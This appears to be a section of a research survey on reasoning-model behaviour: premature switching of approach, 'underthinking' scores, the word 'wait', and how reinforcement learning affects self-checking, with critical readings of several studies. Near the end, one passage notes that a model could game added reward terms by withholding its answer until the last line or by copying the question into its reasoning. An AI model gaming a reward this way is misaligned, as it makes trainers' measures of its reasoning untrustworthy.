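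Departing from a plan can sometimes seem more goal-directed than following it. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, as one would expect if it reproduced bugs only when doing so was useful. It could also have learned to associate certain kinds of bug report with certain workflows, without weighing whether reproduction was needed.

Freedom to revise a plan doesn't always help. In Oota and colleagues' study, all three models solved more ALFWorld tasks with sequential plans, which can be revised, than with predefined ones. On SWE-bench, Qwen and Gemma did better with predefined plans. Qwen scored 30.3% with predefined plans and 23.9% with sequential ones, while Gemma scored 24.7% and 17.0%.

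A better test of goal pursuit would make one planned step impossible while leaving another route to the goal. In the mug example, the experimenter could move the mug from the countertop to a cupboard in half of the runs. An agent pursuing the goal should search elsewhere when the countertop is empty, then return to the plan once it has the mug. If it also leaves the countertop without the mug when the mug is there, it is abandoning a workable plan too soon.

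## Abandoned subgoals and premature changes of approach

A model solving a problem in text can also abandon a workable plan too soon. Suppose it has factored 360 as 2³ · 3² · 5 and is one line from the answer when it writes "Alternatively, I could list the divisors in pairs". This change of approach is called a thought switch, and here it wastes effort. If the model had misfactored 360, the same switch might have led it to the right answer. The sentence alone doesn't show whether the dropped approach could have worked, so researchers need another way to tell.

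### Finding a promising thought

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, studied changes of approach in QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. They call the text between two changes a thought. They read QwQ's traces and collected phrases that signal a change, such as "alternatively". Llama-3.3-70B then searched each trace for these phrases and judged whether each one marked a real change or was just a way of writing. One QwQ trace contained 25 thoughts.

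They then gave each thought to two R1 distillations, together with the problem and its correct answer. Each judge decided whether the thought could lead to that answer and rated its own confidence out of 2. A thought counted as correct if either judge gave it a 2. Wang and colleagues call the habit of dropping such thoughts underthinking, and they measure it in wrong answers only:

underthinking score = average of (1 − T̂ / T)

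T is the trace's length in tokens, and T̂ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first correct thought. If the first correct thought in a failed 8,000-token trace ends at token 2,000, the wasted share is 1 − 2,000/8,000 = 0.75. In the trace with 25 thoughts, the judges accepted the first one, which ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the wasted share is about 0.95. A trace with no correct thought has a wasted share of 0 because the model abandoned nothing useful.

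Average scores ranged from 37.0% to 75.7% across models and benchmarks, and more than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. These figures suggest that models often have the right idea and drop it, but errors by the judges could produce similar figures. Wang and colleagues tested the judges on the last thought of 90 AIME traces, and the judges accepted about 18% of the thoughts that had led to wrong answers. If a trace contains ten hopeless thoughts of equal length, and the judges make independent errors at that rate, the chance that they accept at least one is 1 − 0.818¹⁰, or 87%. The average score would be about 52%, in the middle of the published range, even though the model never had a good idea. The judges may be more accurate on earlier thoughts, which the test did not cover.

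Some of the scores also come from very few traces. R1 scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and QwQ scored 65.0%. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that R1 stays more focused on these problems, but R1's score came from only eight wrong answers on 30 problems. When they later sampled each problem 32 times, their results implied scores of about 56% for R1 and 66% for QwQ, a much smaller difference.

### Switching in right and wrong answers

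On average, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more switches of approach, so the model switched roughly 1.6 times as often per token. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra length to the switching. But a hard problem can make an answer longer, more likely to be wrong and more likely to contain several approaches, even if none of these causes the others. On MATH-500, the number of thoughts rose steadily with the difficulty of the problem.

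Differences between problems can't be the whole explanation, because longer attempts also fail more often on the same problem. In another test, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME 2024 problem and kept the shortest. This raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation of R1 from 61.3% to 77.5%, compared with 68.9% for a majority vote. The method doesn't alter any of the attempts, so it can't show whether the extra length or switching caused the failures.

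### Penalising switch words

To test that, Wang and colleagues made switching less likely by subtracting a constant α from the logits of words such as "alternatively" during the first β tokens of each thought. They chose α = 3 and β = 600 using problems from AIME 2022 and 2023.

Subtracting 3 from a word's logit divides its odds by e³, or about 20. This lowers a switch word's probability from 0.5 to about 0.05, but from 0.99 only to about 0.83, so the model can still switch when a switch word is almost certain. The penalty also ends after 600 tokens. It is therefore much weaker than NoWait's outright ban on "wait" and similar words.

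| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without → with penalty (%) | Switch words per answer |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1 → 83.7 | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA-Diamond | 57.6 → 59.1 | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 → 44.1 | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 → 64.1 | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 → 74.8 | 13.8 → 5.7 |

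Accuracy rose in every row, which is some evidence that early switching causes failures. But larger reductions in switching didn't consistently bring larger gains. The largest gain, 5.8 points, came with the smallest reduction in switch words, 14%, while R1 used 59% fewer switch words and gained one point. Perhaps most of the switches that the penalty removed from R1's reasoning were harmless. QwQ may also have gained more on AIME because the researchers tuned its penalty on similar problems.

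The underthinking score also fell, from 40.6% to 35.8% for QwQ on AIME 2024, but this adds little evidence. The version used here scores every right answer as zero, so it falls whenever accuracy rises. Dividing by the share of wrong answers gives the average score for wrong answers alone, which was 66% without the penalty and 64% with it. By this measure, the remaining wrong answers showed almost as much underthinking as before.

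Instructions worked less well than the penalty. Prompting R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway reduced switch words only from 13.8 to 12.0 per answer, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

### Returning the model to a dropped approach

A penalty discourages good and bad switches alike. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, tried to reverse only the bad ones:

1. The system watches for a phrase such as "Alternatively".
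2. A process reward model, which is a separate model trained to score steps of reasoning, scores the thought that the model has just dropped.
3. If the score is above 0.7, the system deletes the text after that thought. It then inserts a prompt saying that the idea seems promising and telling the model to explore it thoroughly.
4. The model continues from there. The system intervenes at most three times per problem.

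QwQ-32B's reported score rose from 79.5% to 86.7% on AIME 2024 and from 63.3% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. The 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation rose from 30.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025. The average time per AIME 2024 problem fell by 14% to 35%, even though the system also runs a second model with 7 billion parameters. Shorter answers explain only part of this speedup, since the 7B distillation's time fell by 35% but its answer length fell by just 3%.

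The gains also depend on an exact setting of the threshold. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Model | No intervention (%) | Threshold 0.69 (%) | Threshold 0.70 (%) | Threshold 0.71 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 63.3 |
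| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 73.3 |

Moving the SmartSwitch threshold 0.01 away from 0.70 removes the whole gain for three models and nearly all of it for the other two, although such a small change should affect only a few decisions about which thoughts to revisit. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as averages over 32 responses, but every SmartSwitch score in their main AIME results and in this table corresponds to a whole number of problems solved out of 30, as a single run would give. The peak at 0.70 therefore looks more like chance, or the result of choosing the best setting on the test problems, than a real optimum.

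On AIME 2025, the 1.5B distillation scored 20.0% when left alone, 18.9% when the system sent it back at every switch (up to three times), and 36.7% when the reward model chose which switches to reverse. If this comparison holds up, it suggests that persisting helps only when the dropped thought was a good one. However, three other reward models, one with 72 billion parameters, raised the score only to between 21.1% and 24.8%. Zhang and colleagues say that some of these models can't process long enough inputs.

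Even a solid gain would be hard to interpret here, because a 7B reward model may have more mathematical knowledge than the 1.5B model it guides. Its choices give the smaller model outside information about which approach is right, so the smaller model might not have succeeded by persisting on its own.

### A million traces

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* covers far more traces but doesn't check whether the dropped approach was any good. The researchers trained three models with GRPO and collected traces at checkpoints during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B worked on MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles to free a trapped car. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B worked only on MATH-500. A trace counted as having a shift if it contained a cue such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the model then substantially revised its approach. By this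 definition, 6.31% of more than a million traces had a shift.

Across Qwen2.5-1.5B's 723,200 traces, accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in those without. This comparison is misleading because it combines three tasks with quite different rates of shifting and success.

| Task | Traces | With a shift (%) | Right answers with a shift (%) | Right answers without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
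| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| MATH-500 | 320,000 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, whether or not it changed its approach. Rush Hour accounts for about 83% of the traces with a shift in approach but only 41% of those without. Even if traces with a shift were as accurate as the others on the same task, pooled accuracy would still be about 5% with a shift and 16% without.

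On crosswords, traces with a shift did better. The prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so these shifts weren't entirely spontaneous. When the researchers compared traces on the same clue, the advantage shrank to about 3 points, which could be chance.

The 18-point gap on MATH-500 also mixes easy and hard problems. When the researchers compared traces on the same problem, those with a shift had about an 8-point lower chance of a right answer. The estimates for the two larger models were about 8 and 5 points. Less than half of the original gap therefore remained. Shifts may themselves do harm, or they may occur in attempts that have already gone wrong.

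The length limit could contribute to the harm. The MATH-500 prompt capped each answer at 750 tokens, so a model that changes its approach after 500 has little room left to finish, and switching would do more damage than in an ordinary reasoning trace. DeepSeek-R1, tested with the same prompt format, solved only 54.3% of MATH-500 problems in traces without a shift. A later version of R1 missed just eight of the 500 problems, as counted by Kang and colleagues. The setup evidently kept R1 well below its usual performance, so R1's results under it are weak evidence about full-length traces.

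### Forcing a second pass

In another experiment from the same paper, each model was queried again after it finished an answer, with the same settings and the added text "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, this produced the rise from 32.2% to 40.6% mentioned earlier. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong.

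The second pass corrected 23% of the model's wrong answers and changed 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy improved because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Llama-3.1-8B started with more right answers, but it changed 37% of them to wrong ones and corrected 22% of its wrong answers, so its accuracy fell from 44.2% to 40.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 6 points.

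Forced reconsideration helps a model whose spontaneous changes of approach go with worse answers, but the two happen under different conditions. A model often changes approach spontaneously because its attempt is going badly. The researchers imposed the second pass on good and bad attempts alike. That pass also came after a complete answer and had its own allowance of tokens, whereas a change in mid-trace has to use whatever remains. The forced pass therefore doesn't show how changing approach more or less often within the first attempt would have affected the answer.

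Simply trying again can't explain the gain. A fresh attempt from the original prompt would, on average, be right 32.2% of the time, just like the first, and the researchers scored the second answer whether or not the first had been right. Something about the second query must have helped. The model may have benefited from the cue's suggestion that the first answer was wrong, from extra tokens, or from seeing its earlier attempt, if that was still in its input.

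The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers tried three other wordings of the cue, but each also suggests a mistake. As with budget forcing, a better control would use neutral wording with the same input and the same number of tokens.

### Does switching cause failure?

Switching could cause failure by taking the model away from an approach that would have worked, or a struggling model could be more likely both to switch and to fail. The second passes offer some evidence for the latter explanation. At the highest temperature, Llama's MATH-500 traces with a shift were 17.7 points less accurate than those without one. When the model answered again, its accuracy was still 14.4 points lower where the first trace had contained a shift. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap fell from 30.4 to 19.7 points. Much of the gap persisted in the new answers, as expected if shifts mostly occurred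 on problems the model found hard. The comparison is rough because the second passes covered only some of the traces and the first attempt may have influenced the second.

Timing doesn't settle the matter either, because reconsiderations and jumps in a probe's reading came in no consistent order. The penalty experiment is better evidence that switching does some harm, because it reduced how often models switched and accuracy rose. But the penalty didn't distinguish promising approaches from dead ends, and most of the gains were small.

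Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, made that separation by using tasks where a program can check whether an approach could still succeed. One is the 24 Game, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 6, 4, 1 and 1, a model might start with 6 − 1 = 5. This looks unpromising, but (5 + 1) · 4 makes 24, so abandoning this approach would be premature. If the model starts with 6 + 4 = 10, no combination of 10, 1 and 1 makes 24, so abandoning the approach is justified. The other tasks were logic puzzles and planning problems.

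A language model labelled what each step in Qwen3-8B's traces did, such as deriving a result or starting a new hypothesis. A program then used these labels to build a tree of the approaches Qwen3-8B tried and what it had established in each. A detector based on words like "alternatively" flagged some steps as premature switches, but half of those steps left an approach that had reached a dead end. A penalty on such words would therefore suppress justified switches about as often as premature ones.

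Premature switches were only weakly linked to wrong answers. The table gives an odds ratio for each kind of event, which is the odds of a wrong answer in traces with the event divided by the odds in traces without it, for the same task and trace length. The last column applies each ratio to a hypothetical model that would otherwise be wrong 20% of the time.

| Event in the trace | Odds ratio | Wrong answers, if otherwise 20% |
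|---|---|---|
| Leaving an approach that could still succeed | 1.07 | 21% |
| Dropping an achievable subgoal for good | 1.24 | 24% |
| Deriving a result that doesn't follow | 2.90 | 42% |
| Committing to an answer that contradicts earlier results or the task | 10.12 | 72% |

The main harm from premature switching was wasted work. After leaving an approach that could still succeed, the model typically spent about 21% of the trace's tokens on other work before returning to it. For dropped subgoals, it spent about 47%. Li and colleagues found that the model usually still reached the answer, either by going back or by taking another route. For example, a model that abandons the factorisation of 360 can still count its 24 divisors by listing them in pairs.

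This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it has limits. Comparing only traces of the same length leaves out any harm that switching does by making a trace longer. The model may also have been unable to complete an approach that could succeed in principle. Four annotators reviewed steps that ARBOR had flagged as underthinking and confirmed only 32% of them. Li and colleagues had also shown them the chain of results behind each dropped approach, because it is rarely possible to tell from the text alone whether an approach was still viable.

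In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested dropped thoughts by making the model finish them. They split traces at switch phrases and at paragraph breaks where the model was very uncertain about its next words. They then gave the model only the question and one thought, suppressed words such as "wait" and "but", and let it continue to an answer. They counted the thought as promising if the answer was right. This is more practical than asking a judge, but it needs a comparison with no thought supplied, because even an empty thought would pass on a problem the model can solve from the question alone.

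They then trained each model to prefer the completed thought over the text that had originally followed it. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, the results were:

| Model | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −30.0% | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | −34.5% | +4.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −19.3% | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −20.4% | +2.9 |

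The training used only mathematics problems, yet Qwen3-8B gained 11.4 points on the coding benchmark. Peng and colleagues see this as evidence that the models learned a general ability to avoid unnecessary switches. But every preferred example was a complete solution with the right answer, and training on such solutions could improve accuracy without making the models more persistent. A comparison with training on equally short, correct solutions written from scratch would help separate the two effects.

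The token savings are consistent with the finding of Li and colleagues that premature switching mostly wastes work. Given the accuracy gains, switching may also make some answers worse. Both studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so we can't infer from them how often the strongest closed models abandon good approaches.

A more decisive experiment would intervene at the point where a model writes "Alternatively". From there, researchers could run many continuations in which the model is free to switch and many in which it must keep its approach for a while. They would test approaches that could still succeed separately from dead ends. If premature switching causes failures, forcing the model to stay should raise accuracy after a correct factorisation of 360. If the model switches only because it is struggling, staying should make little difference after a correct factorisation.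 After a wrong one, staying should lower accuracy under either explanation, unless the model finds the mistake without changing its approach.

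## What training contributes to checking

Most of the tests so far examine fully trained models. To find out where a model's checking comes from, researchers compare one model at several stages of training, or train the same base model in different ways. Training could teach a model to make checks that work, to use the wording of checks, or both, and the two may appear at different stages.

### Where "wait" comes from

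Kou and colleagues counted "wait" in the MATH-500 answers of 120 models and traced several of the models back through their training. They treated a base model as lacking the word if it used "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens.

Their collection included 18 zero-RL runs from base models that lacked the word "wait". In 17 of them the word stayed below that level, although accuracy across the 18 runs rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. By contrast, when similar bases were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 of the 14 resulting models adopted the word. The table gives some examples.

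| Starting model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | zero-RL | 16.9 → 76.0 | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | zero-RL | 21.4 → 75.8 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | zero-RL (General-Reasoner) | 71.2 → 79.0 | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | fine-tuning on R1's traces | 35.8 → 89.5 | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3-7B, after early pretraining | mid-training | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
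| OLMo-3-7B, finished base | RL-Zero | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |

Accuracy rose partly because some base models handled the prompt badly before training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.2%, 48.2% or 61.6% on MATH-500 before training, depending on which recipe's prompt and settings Kou and colleagues used. Some of the median gain therefore probably comes from learning to answer in the expected format. But the models trained from this base reached good accuracy, 76% to 82%, while hardly ever writing "wait".

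The one exception among the zero-RL runs was Qwen3-4B trained with a recipe called General-Reasoner. It wrote "wait" about 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open a correction such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model had already picked up the word from reasoning data in its pretraining. The recipe mattered too, since their own zero-RL run from the same base ended at only 0.03 per 1,000 tokens.

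The exception among the fine-tuned models, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, wrote "wait" 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and opened sentences with "but" far more often. It counts as an exception because the cutoff for adopting the word was 0.5 for fine-tuned models, compared with 0.05 for the zero-RL runs. Using the same cutoff for both groups sharpens the contrast. At 0.05, all 14 fine-tuned models and one of the 18 zero-RL models write the word. At 0.5, 13 fine-tuned models and no zero-RL models do.

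OLMo-3 began using "wait" during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, which here included thinking traces. In the same stage, the model went from solving almost no problems to solving over a third of them. Human experts judged only 15 of 27 sampled uses of "wait" after mid-training to be reflective.

### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

RL-Zero then raised the rate in OLMo-3 to about 12.7 per 1,000 tokens, or one "wait" in every 79. The share of uses written with a comma ("Wait,") fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, and runs such as "Wait, wait" became more common. On one problem that the model solved both before and after training, uses rose from 10 to 36 in solutions of fairly similar length. The base model used the word in the question "Wait, is that correct?", while the trained model also used it in the statement "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

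In the planted-error test, "wait" had also become better at distinguishing errors from correct steps, even though that last example looks like pure habit. The same training can evidently strengthen a useful signal and add many uses of it that serve no purpose.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model use "wait" more often. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, and the word's frequency fell to 0.81 times its original rate. In the released RL-Zero run, it had risen to 1.58 times that rate by step 400.

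They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with the word. The model then wrote it 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so training may have favoured shorter responses. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a higher limit, and "wait" again almost disappeared. A comparison model whose traces opened with "Next," reached about the same accuracy, 66.6% against 68.2%. Kou and colleagues conclude that the training penalised the word itself. I think length could still have contributed, because 23.3% of responses hit even the higher limit at the start of training. The experiment also added a word to solutions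 that were already correct, so it is weak evidence on whether GRPO would remove checks that catch errors.

### When the judge gets the trend wrong

Researchers often use a language model to label revisions and measure whether they become more common. In the expert audit described earlier, which used traces from this OLMo-3 run, one such judge's labels showed revision falling, while the experts' labels showed it rising. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had labeled many revisions in the base model's traces where the experts found none. Across the full set of traces, it counted 18.0 revisions per 100 sentences in the base model and 13.8 in the final model. Alongside the rising count of "wait", that drop would have suggested that the word was marking revision less often.

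The judge agreed fairly well with the experts on individual sentences, with a kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.71 for the second judge, which got the trend right. A comparison between checkpoints can therefore be misleading even with moderate agreement, if the judge makes more mistakes on one checkpoint than the other. The human figures are also rough. The experts' estimate for the late checkpoint is 15.9%, with an interval from 4.4% to 36.0%. They settled each label by discussion, so there is no measure of how often they would have disagreed.

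The same difficulty spoiled a test of the effect of "wait". Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," or "Next," after correct steps and compared how often the model revised the step. By the judge's labels, "Wait," produced more revisions at every stage of training. The difference was 36 percentage points in the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which never writes the word. If the labels were reliable, this would be evidence that a model can respond to a cue it doesn't use. But the judge agreed poorly with the experts on 40 of these continuations (a kappa of 0.3), and an automatic measure based on changed numbers failed its accuracy check. Kou and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

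### Repair in models that rarely say "wait"

A model can check without using this vocabulary, so the word and the behaviour may have different origins. Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about the behaviour in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*. They tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3, saved during pretraining, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues report that the finished 7B base model of this family writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens.

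Each checkpoint received a question and a misleading solution, followed by "Wait,", and had to continue from there. For word problems, DeepSeek-V3 made the misleading solutions by turning a correct solution into a short program, changing an operation or dropping a step, and translating the program back into text. The researchers kept only the versions that led to a different answer. Five other datasets covered code, logic, trivia and a cleaned-up version of the same word problems.

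The checkpoints recovered at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset. That is an easy threshold to meet, since one dataset has over 9,000 problems. The rise in accuracy with pretraining compute is more informative. Accuracy had correlations of 0.70 to 0.84 with the logarithm of compute.

Shah and colleagues split the right answers into two kinds. Explicit reflection means that the model pointed out a mistake and addressed it, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. They count every other right answer as implicit reflection, although silently bypassing an error, as models do in other planted-error tests, need not involve reflection. This category also includes some explicit corrections, because DeepSeek-V3 missed 24% to 39% of those that people had labelled. Even so, on word problems, explicit reflection rose strongly with pretraining, while implicit reflection showed no trend.

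They then compared three endings for the misleading solution: nothing, "Wait,", and "Wait, I made a mistake". On the cleaned-up word problems, they report that the results fit this formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = e · B + (1 − e) · A

Here e is the share of responses with explicit reflection after "Wait,", B is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and A is the implicit accuracy with nothing added. In a made-up case where e is 0.4, B is 0.6 and A is 0.2, the formula gives 0.4 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.36. When a checkpoint responded to "Wait," by pointing out an error, its accuracy was about the same as after "Wait, I made a mistake"; otherwise, it was about the same as with nothing added.

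Shah and colleagues say this establishes a causal role for explicit reflection. Adding "Wait," raised accuracy, which is good evidence that the cue matters. The formula is weaker evidence about reflection, because the model may point out errors mainly in the problems it finds easy. Every solution was wrong, so, as in Tsui's experiments with the same cue, we can't tell how many correct ones a checkpoint would have made wrong.

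Checkpoints did much worse with their own mistakes. With further pretraining, they pointed out errors in their word-problem solutions more often (a correlation of 0.75), but their accuracy improved much less consistently (0.26 and 0.32). Low repair rates are expected because the test used only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong. The checkpoints may have become better at detecting errors before they could fix them, or just more likely to object.

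### What answer-only rewards do

Base models can already repair some errors, but Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that reinforcement learning often doesn't strengthen the reasoning that leads to right answers. They trained small instruction-tuned models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks from geometry to matrix puzzles, rewarding only the final answer, and then measured the reasoning in two ways.

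Causal importance uses forced answering after every token of the trace:

causal importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model is as sure of 24 before it factors 360 as it is at the end, the score is near zero.

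Sufficiency measures whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers removed the answer from the trace and had GPT-4o mini solve the problem twice, once with the question and the trace and once with the trace alone. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. "360 = 2³ · 3² · 5, so add one to each exponent and multiply" should score 1, while "apply the usual formula" should score 0.

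After training, causal importance was lower on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency was lower on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On a matrix transformation task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague outline of the steps.

Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer immediately, to test whether the reasoning was needed. The models that reasoned scored about 5 points lower than these on tasks where both measures had ended low, but 18 points higher on tasks where either measure had ended high. The two measures are more credible because the results of this separate experiment are consistent with them.

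Causal importance is a poor measure of checking, though. Once a model has settled on an answer, each further token counts as zero in the average. A trace that reaches the answer 24 halfway through and then rechecks it until the end would score about half as much as one that stops at 24, even if the check could have caught a mistake. The score therefore reflects whether the answer depended on the working, but a useful check can lower it.

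Two changes to the training helped. In the first, the researchers chose eight tasks on which the model scored near zero and fine-tuned it on a few traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. The table gives approximate final scores.

| Expert traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
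| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The traces may have taught the model methods it didn't know, rather than a general habit of using its reasoning. Neither measure isolates checks, and the improvement may come mostly from the reasoning before the first answer, as it did when Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on traces cut at successive answers.

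For the second change, which needed no expert, Yu and colleagues added one of the two scores to the reward. This generally raised both scores and left accuracy about the same. A model could exploit the causal score by holding back its answer until the last line, and the sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested for copying by removing restatements of the question, and the sufficiency score still improved.

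### Rewarding the verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded checking directly. They trained three Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models on mathematics problems as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The researchers select a batch with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
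4. The model judges each one, and earns a reward if its verdict matches the program's.

The model gets no reward for solving a problem. Only half the cases contain errors, so a model that objected to everything would be right half the time. This equal split makes false alarms count against the model as much as missed errors.

The table compares this with ordinary training on the same problems, averaged over six benchmarks.

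| Model | Trained to solve: accuracy (%) | Tokens | Trained to judge: accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 | 1,604 | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 3,273 | 29.5 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 4,458 | 38.4 | 1,152 |

On average, models that had only practised judging solved problems about as well as models that had practised solving them, with much shorter traces. But the 7B model scored lower after learning to judge than after learning to solve on AMC (59.7% against 65.3%) and AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%). The smallest model may also be a weak test, because neither kind of training changed it much. In a separate comparison using majority votes on MATH-500, it scored 52.2% untrained, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to judge.

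Chen and colleagues argue that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to verify answers. Their results support this for the two smaller models. When the 1.5B model judged solutions by a model distilled from R1, its accuracy was 45.6% before either kind of training, 46.0% after learning to solve problems and 62.3% after learning to judge solutions. At 7B, the two kinds of training raised accuracy from 64.5% to almost the same level, 68.8% and 69.5%.

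They also tested whether the models could correct errors partway through a solution. GPT-4.1 rewrote the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes, and the models continued from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than the untrained one, while training to solve helped only slightly. This is the best evidence here that training can improve how models correct errors, not just how they talk about them. It would be stronger if the test had included unaltered beginnings for comparison.

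Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter traces to fewer "fake" checks, but they didn't count checks or test whether the remaining ones worked. Training a model to judge solutions never rewards it for writing a long one, which alone may explain the shorter traces. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the highest average accuracy for the 1.5B and 7B models, at 22.7% and 40.3%. For the 3B model, it came within 0.1 percentage points of training only on judging.

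### Whether idle checks are inevitable

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to make idle checks inevitable. Most zero-RL runs on base models that didn't already use "wait" never produced it, and one small model lost it after researchers had introduced it. But reinforcement learning can make the habit much stronger, as it did in OLMo-3. The effect depends on the starting model and the details of the training.

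Directly rewarding a model's verdicts favours accurate checks, at least of finished answers. However, all three models that Chen and colleagues trained began as ordinary instruction-tuned models. A model distilled from long traces has already been trained on thousands of examples of human-like hesitation. Nobody in these studies tested whether learning to judge would make such a model's existing checks more accurate, remove the idle ones, or leave them in place.
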